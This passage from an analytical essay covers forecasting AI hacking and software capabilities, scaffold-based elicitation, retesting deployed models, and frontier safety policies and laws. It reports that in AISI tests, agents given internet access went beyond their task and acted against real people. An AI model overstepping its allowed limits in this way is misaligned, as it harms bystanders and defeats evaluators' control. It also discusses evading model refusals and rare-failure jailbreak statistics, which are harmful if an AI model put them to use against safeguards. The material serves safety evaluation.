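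In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. For software tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months originally to 3.6 months by November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

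These differences look small but grow quickly over the length of a project:

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks to 2025 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 102 times |

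If AISI's second estimate was right, a developer that used the first to plan six months ahead would have been wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Over two years, the error would be a factor of more than four.

Some revisions reflect better measurement rather than faster progress. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. A forecaster could have raised the predicted growth for 2026 from 4.6 times to 6.9 times just by switching to the new tasks.

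Equal steps in time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 required relatively little improvement in ability. This can't explain the speed of growth in 2026, when the best models were already far beyond 30 minutes.

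Doubling times are still more dependable than horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individual people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that moves the date on which a model crosses a danger threshold more than four months earlier or later. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the check could not cover.

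AISI's estimate of 4.7 months was also fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But this only tests whether one unusual model caused the past trend. The next model could still be unusual, and AISI says that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

The forecast also assumes a shape for the curve. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. It also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different predictions of where the curve will level off. Developers can't tell from past data of this kind when growth will slow, and the data showed little sign of the recent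 acceleration before it happened.

The acceleration a forecaster sees also depends on the test conditions. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. AISI's trend also depends on its token limit. A developer should therefore use a trend measured under conditions close to those of the builder it is worried about.

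### A sudden improvement in pretraining

Part of G comes from pretraining, where progress had been slow and regular for years. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

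Extending the first line in January 2026 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by the end of the year, whereas the second line implies about 0.13. The earlier points gave no reason to expect the larger fall. METR had excluded this kind of break from its finding of low risk two months earlier. However, the break's effect on what agents could do is much less clear than its effect on loss.

The faster fall in loss since the break may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had given a similar description of the model that arrived around the time of the break. A few months of data can't show whether this was a single catch-up or a lasting acceleration. The difference is large for a model due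 in late 2027, because loss would go back to falling by about 0.02 a year after a catch-up.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR presented this hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports. If the hypothesis is right, how much an improvement in pretraining helps an agent could depend on how long the agent may work, and a forecast of loss would have to be paired with a forecast of how well the model uses extra tokens.

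### The record of other forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

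| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Had solved hundreds by October 2026 |

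Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most but still too low, and Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

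Most of these misses have the same cause. Progress sped up around 2024 and stayed fast, so a dozen forecasts that were too low may amount to only one or two separate errors. If progress had slowed instead, nearly all of them would have been too high. An assessor shouldn't simply compensate by predicting faster progress in every future forecast. But in Todd's record, splitting the difference between an old trend and a new one has led to errors, and it would be safer to work out the consequences of each.

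Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd and other forecasters who expected little change in employment and economic growth by now were right.

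Cotra's forecast shows why forecasts shouldn't be graded too early. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After the result for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra called the prediction much too conservative. By November, METR's highest figure was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, though METR had changed its tasks since then.

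All of these forecasts concern tests, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work looks very different. Naam compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

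The companies' figures cover messier work than METR's tasks, so some gap is unsurprising. For a planned model, the size of the gap matters most when the danger involves long, messy work, such as running a research programme or staying hidden in a defended network. Searching a copy of a program for flaws is much more like a benchmark task, so the faster trends are probably the better guide to that kind of danger.

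## Why deployed systems are hard to forecast

After training, the developer can test agents built from the model's weights. But it still has to predict what other people will build later, and tests before release are weak evidence about that.

Clymer calls a deployment stationary if the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When a company runs one model in one scaffold, with the same tools and users, its deployment is nearly stationary for a few weeks. In such a deployment, a strong team of testers, such as Clymer's 100 contractors, can stand in for a known group of users.

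Most deployments change over time. Contractors who test a model in the autumn cannot use a better fine-tuning method published the following spring, and no team can anticipate everyone's future research. If the contractors fail to get dangerous help from the model, that is good evidence that others could not have got it that autumn, but weaker evidence that they could not get it in the spring.

### What changes after release

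New scaffolds have produced some of the clearest gains. MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics contests, gave three leading models the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, Grok-4 21% and GPT-5 38%. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold, made of little more than prompts, that got five of the six problems right with each of these models.

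The model writes a solution and improves it. It then strictly grades its work, lists the errors and gaps, revises the solution, and grades it again. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes five gradings. Part of the gain comes from extra thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, which is too few for a typical Olympiad problem, and the scaffold gives it a new allowance at each step. Huang and Yang also ran the procedure several times without setting the number of runs in advance, so they may have used much more computing than MathArena did. But when MathArena later ran the scaffold on a contest for university students, Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which moved it from 92nd place to third against 434 human contestants.

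An outside company called Poetiq got a similar result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified that Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by repeatedly revising candidate solutions. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. The scaffold still scored higher and cost less than Google's own mode for hard problems, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

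Both tasks suit this kind of scaffold because a model can check a proof line by line and test a rule against the examples. ARC Prize notes that each such scaffold had so far worked in only one domain, and only where the model already knew the subject. Still, the gains are far larger than those from commercial scaffolds on programming tasks, so an evaluator who finds a small gain in one field can't assume the gain will be small in another.

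A released model can also become more useful because a different model improves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in a situation believe or want. The stronger models could practise on 5% of the questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights. Some of that ability belongs to the scaffold, because on one of the four question sets the stronger models found rules that could produce the answers without GPT-5.4-mini. But the scaffolds also got better when their builder reasoned for longer, so an old model may become capable of more whenever a better scaffold builder is released.

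Automatic improvement of scaffolds doesn't always work. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents with a fixed scaffold and four hours per task achieved an average speedup of 1.44 times. A scaffold that had gone through automatic improvement beforehand did worse, at 1.28 times. Agents that rewrote their own scaffold during the task reached 1.70 times and cost less to run. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), however, an automatic search done in advance found a scaffold that raised accuracy on Olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

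Other changes need no new ideas. If token prices fall to a tenth, Poetiq's method will cost about $3 per puzzle, and many more people will be able to afford it. Anyone who has the weights can also keep fine-tuning them on better data.

Customers also connect models to new tools and data. An agent that could only read a few files during testing may, a year later, have access to a company's email, customer records and payments. People may also find a better way to work with the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) compares two trials in which doctors diagnosed the same written cases. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In the second, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to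 between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Similarly, evaluators could wrongly conclude that a model doesn't help novices with dangerous laboratory work if the people they watch use it badly.

### Far more attempts than in any test

Even if nothing else changed after testing, users would make far more requests than testers. A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose one request in 100,000 gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous substance. Testers who make 1,000 requests have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If users make a million, the chance that it happens at least once is 99.995%.

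Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each request, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer contains the dangerous information, which is often tiny without being zero. They found that the highest p among n requests follows a regular pattern:

−log p = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the ten most successful requests in the test. Suppose the best of 100 requests causes a failure once in 100 million attempts (p = 10⁻⁸), and the best of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (p = 10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. The best of 10,000 requests should then cause a failure once in 100 attempts, and the best of 100,000 once in ten. Testers who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

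Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the worst request's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The method assumes that users send the same kinds of request as the testers and don't adapt to the model's answers. It can therefore forecast the effect of more attempts, but not of cleverer ones. Once somebody publishes a new way around the model's refusals, attackers have little reason to send the kinds of request that the curve was fitted to.

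### Testing again, with a response ready

Clymer proposes repeating the tests as conditions change, which treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods of stable conditions. The developer relies on each result only for a limited time. If a new result is too high, the developer can add monitoring, restrict a feature, close accounts or withdraw the model.

Developers have to test a model and add safeguards before improvements use up its safety margin. If the margin covers six months of improvement, a developer that tests every four months, takes one month to run the tests and needs two more to add a safeguard could be seven months behind. In the worst case, the model would be dangerous for a month before the safeguard was ready. The developer can shorten the delay by also testing whenever something relevant appears. For example, Poetiq published its scaffold, so Google could have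 begun adapting it for tests of dangerous abilities immediately.

Evaluators must also be able to keep testing. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after an incident it reported in August (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

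The tests also need to become harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had already completed an easier attack, The Last Ones, in April, and an evaluator who kept repeating that test might have missed much of this difference.

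All of this helps only if the developer can still act on the results, whether or not a law requires it to test again. Clymer's condition is that the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

### What the developer can see and undo

How well the remedy works depends on who has access to the model and in what form.

| Access | What the developer can see | What it can undo | How far ahead it must forecast |
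|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Prompts, scaffolds and records of every run | It can stop the model at once, but can't reverse damage already done | To the next review, perhaps days or weeks away |
| Hosted service | Text going into and out of the model | It can restrict or withdraw the model, but can't take back its answers | To the next test, plus the time needed to respond |
| Hosted service with fine-tuning | The same text, plus the training examples and customised copies | It can also delete the copies and close the fine-tuning service | The same period, allowing for the best copy a customer could train |
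| Open weights | What users choose to publish | Nothing | Until the weights no longer add to what people could do without them |

Even internal use is hard to forecast, because staff change how they use a model as they come to trust it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that the company often gave the model wider powers than earlier models, with less frequent human check-ins. Anthropic had reviewed an early version for 24 hours before releasing it widely within the company on 24 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. It argues that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A one-day review could easily miss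 both what a model tends to do and the most it can do, though the evidence here concerns only its tendencies.

A company that hosts a model doesn't see its customers' scaffolds, because they run on the customers' own computers. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts and models from different companies. Closing the accounts stops further use, but the attacker keeps any break-in program the model has already written and any other model trained on its answers.

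A company that runs a fine-tuning service can read the training examples and test each customised copy before the customer uses it. But it also has more agents to worry about, and a test of the original model is poor evidence about them.

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, whatever later tests find. Testing again is still useful, since a bad result can warn hospitals and software companies to improve their defences. But the forecast has to reach much further ahead, to the point where other free models are just as good. Suppose a newly published model raises a criminal group's success rate by 12 percentage points over what it could otherwise achieve. Enhancements add another 8 points within a year, and after two years other free models are just as good. The developer needs to forecast the 20-point peak before publishing, but a test on release day shows only 12.

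If someone steals the weights, the last row of the table applies to the thief, whatever form of access the developer had chosen.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A verdict can also be out of date because evaluators tested an earlier version of the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and may give outside evaluators an early one. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and restricted because of its hacking ability.

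AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 of the 32 steps. No model had completed the attack before. The checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation centred on systems that control industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both.

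The model itself had changed between AISI's two rounds of testing. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points during training, according to its system card, and AISI describes the newer checkpoint as a later iteration of the same model. AISI does not describe the training in between. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds, so a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. So when AISI published its first results later that month, the partners already had a more capable model than the one in the report. The improvement came from Anthropic's own training before release, not from outsiders improving a released model.

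Two published conclusions nevertheless rested on the early version. The system card reports outside tests of an "early snapshot", with results that closely match AISI's. It calls these results a lower bound, since performance was still improving at the token limit. But it also argues that the failure on the industrial simulation limits how large the model's improvement could be, and the newer checkpoint overcame that failure. AISI had been more cautious about the same kind of failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before its skill with industrial systems could be properly tested.

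On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview, having completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts to Mythos Preview's three. Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. But when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it found that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

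Judging by AISI's simulations alone, luck could explain the difference between the checkpoints. If they were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. Assuming ten attempts each at Cooling Tower, it would get all three successes there about 11% of the time. Epoch AI's broader comparison makes it much more likely that the improvement is real.

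A verdict on one checkpoint should include the checkpoint's name, the token budget and the date. A developer with only early results should repeat the tests on the final weights or widen its safety margin to cover the rest of training.

### Deployments whose scaffolds a developer can inspect

Krueger argued in an online exchange that new ways to bring out a model's abilities arrive often and unpredictably, and that testers are competing with the ingenuity of the whole world. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that scaffolds had so far added little compared with the gains from larger models. He also suggested testing directly for abilities that would make scaffolds more effective, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors. If a model passed a threshold for this, its developer could restrict the model to settings where the developer can evaluate the scaffolds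 in advance, for example by keeping its largest model for internal research or sharing it with a few partners.

Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It monitors for several kinds of misuse, including the development of computer worms, but chose not to block the partners' requests because it had vetted the partners. A developer can realistically ask each partner in a group of this size what it has built, and then test the most capable scaffolds itself.

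The restriction may not last. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that lets partners use the model to secure their software, Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon. It planned to make such models generally available once it had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes adding partners in the meantime.

Hubinger's proposal can't work for a product that anyone can sign up for, because the developer can't practically inspect every customer's scaffold before use. Huang and Yang used scaffolds to improve models from three companies, and Poetiq used one to improve a Google model, but neither group was a partner whose scaffold the developer had approved. Their results are also evidence against the claim that scaffolds add little, although that claim has held up fairly well for programming.

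The suggestion to test for self-correction looks better. Huang and Yang's scaffold depends on a model's ability to find errors in proofs, and they report, without giving figures, that the model seldom missed serious ones. An evaluator could have measured this ability before anyone wrote the scaffold. A high score would have been a reason to expect large gains, though the evaluator could not have predicted their size from it.

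Lessons from a restricted deployment can also show that public models can do more than people knew. Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE claims some small open-weight models can recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't mean the small models match Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying users of its public models some tools from Anthropic and its partners. One is a scaffold that maps a program, starts several agents to search it for flaws, and sorts what they find. These customers can now get more out of the public models by using methods developed with Mythos Preview, which most of these customers can't access.

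## What company policies and laws ask for

Retesting a deployed model helps only if the developer does it with agents as good as those outsiders might build. Most promises to do so are voluntary. METR introduced the idea of published safety policies for AI companies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies became a foundation for later laws in the European Union, California and New York.

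Policies and laws differ on which version of a model the developer must test, how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities, how the developer must account for later enhancements, and when it must test again.

### Anthropic's policy

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and use 1% of compute for elicitation. It would also keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. A model that only just passed would therefore have a 1.5-fold margin (6/4) left when a fourfold increase triggered its next test.

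A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and recorded the results on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest tests had been three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged the risk from these shortcomings to be minimal.

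The delay hardly matters, but the missing elicitation might have mattered. Step-by-step reasoning once improved PaLM's performance on school mathematics by more than the whole buffer. Newer models gained less from it, but a team that skips such a technique can't know how much of its buffer is left.

Anthropic concluded that the three-month interval had led its staff to test often rather than well, and extended it to six months. It also replaced the 1% and the sixfold buffer with general requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around refusals. Evaluators tested versions of the model without refusal training, and considered what an attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. This came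 close to ARC Evals' principle, but applied to models that already existed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed those instructions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every public model and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Outsiders' improvements to an old model don't trigger an extra analysis. The reports must include test results, but the policy has no rules about elicitation, doesn't require testing a particular version, and sets no safety margin for later enhancement. Anthropic's staff may still do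 everything the old policy required, but they now decide whether to.

Anthropic's new policy is more exact about attackers. One threshold concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, and a footnote describes the sort of team that might build them, with a few million dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare specialist whom such a team would have to recruit if the best AI models available were those of 2023. This specifies the builder, the approximate spending, and a baseline that doesn't rise when a competitor releases a new model.

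Anthropic also recommends that every leading developer show that such a team could not cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Showing this would require a developer to consider agents that outsiders could make by fine-tuning. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. Its first policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate protections. Anthropic says it changed this because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others continued. It still promises to delay a very capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

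### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers elicitation in more detail. OpenAI tries to approximate everything its assumed attacker could get out of a model. Its evaluators use the highest settings, a version that refuses almost nothing, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It promises to allow for this but doesn't say by how much. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

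How much the evaluators fine-tune a model depends on the access OpenAI plans to give, so they would fine-tune one whose weights OpenAI intends to publish. OpenAI (2023) promised more in the first version of the framework, which called for versions of each model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The newer rule makes sense for customers who can't fine-tune a model, but less sense for a thief, who gets the same weights whether or not OpenAI meant to publish them.

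Google DeepMind builds its framework around capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further protections. In 2025 it promised "early warning" tests that would raise an alert before a model reached such a level. It also said it would try to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that it assessed the systems people were likely to build. This is a milder form of ARC Evals' idea, since these systems may be weaker than the best that people could build. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. Google DeepMind's website describes the aim as detecting dangerous levels throughout a model's life. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update's stronger security requirements but found that Google still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

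All three companies began with fixed triggers for testing, including Google in its first framework (Google DeepMind (2024) has since replaced it), and all three moved away from them:

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: fourfold effective compute or three months. 2024: fourfold or six months | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
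| OpenAI | 2023: more than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | New frontier models, large jumps in capability, and changes such as opening a fine-tuning service |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: sixfold effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | More frequent tests or a lower alert level if progress makes the buffer too small |

The old triggers were easy for outsiders to understand, but they would have worked less well over time. At the doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, time horizons more than triple in six months. The newer triggers are more flexible, and OpenAI's deal sensibly with its own changes, but the newer triggers are weaker when someone else makes the change. When Poetiq published its scaffold, no company had to retest anything unless its own staff judged that the scaffold mattered.

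### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The code is stricter about elicitation and later enhancement than any of the three company policies.

The Code requires signatories to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers realistically could with fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing power at the time of use. Signatories must also match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with the model. When they compare a result with the level of risk they consider acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and the attempts to measure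 one have shown that nobody can yet give a well-founded figure.

Each signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions. This requirement comes closest to what ARC Evals wanted from a developer before a training run, though a company could meet it by forecasting only its own products.

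After the first full assessment, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based on, for instance, time or training compute. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if further post-training, new tools or a larger computing budget materially changes what the model can do. They must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

Under separate guidelines from the European Commission, an outsider who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its Kimi base, so it would be far above that threshold. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a budget of about a tenth of the training cost, would be below it. The rule is a reasonable way to assign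 legal duties, but it isn't a guide to which modifications are dangerous.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it decides when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. The law counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold for a "frontier model".

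SB 53 sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't require developers to leave a safety margin for enhancements or to forecast them. It makes a developer's promises enforceable but puts few requirements on their content. A company could break the law by skipping thorough elicitation it had promised, but could comply easily if it had promised little. The wording of company policies therefore matters more than it did in 2023, and companies have a reason to keep it vague.

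New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe tests of whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying a model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. This is a fair list of the ways to turn a plain model into a dangerous agent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets developers describe their own approach to testing.

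### Companies test weaker versions than attackers could build

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies don't test the versions that matter most. These are models trained on a specific task, such as designing a new bioweapon, to find out how capable the model could become at it. When the essay appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so.

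A commenter who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 remembered warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. Everyone had agreed that they eventually would. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on release day, because people keep writing better scaffolds. The essay's author accepted this, but replied that companies sometimes already have a specialised version internally and don't seem to test even that. Testing those versions is a reasonable minimum because it would require no forecasting.

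OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, later in 2025, is the clearest example of a company following the essay's recommendation. But gpt-oss was an open-weight release, the only case in which the revised framework still specifically called for fine-tuning.

The record for closed models in 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview relied partly on outside tests of an early checkpoint, so those tests covered neither the most capable general version nor a task-specific one. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out had come to depend on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those judgments alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden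 capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

OpenAI was more cautious with its Astra model in one respect. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. In September it confirmed that Astra had. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a capability gets something like a safety margin without having to calculate one, provided that it tries hard enough to find a capability before ruling it out.

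Anthropic's policy counts the threshold for automated AI research as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9²). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic found that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

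As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Anthropic's determination shows that a company can act on a forecast without waiting for a test result, but the wording of a policy can limit what follows. The July version requires Anthropic to get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A determination about future models does not appear to require such a review by itself.

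### The dispute over limits based on perplexity

Late in 2026, the debate shifted from how companies should test models to how capable they should let models become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control of their future. They proposed that the limits change over time and that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

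Jakub Pachocki had proposed their suggested yardstick eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. OpenAI's loss on its own unseen code was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7 (e^0.99), as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

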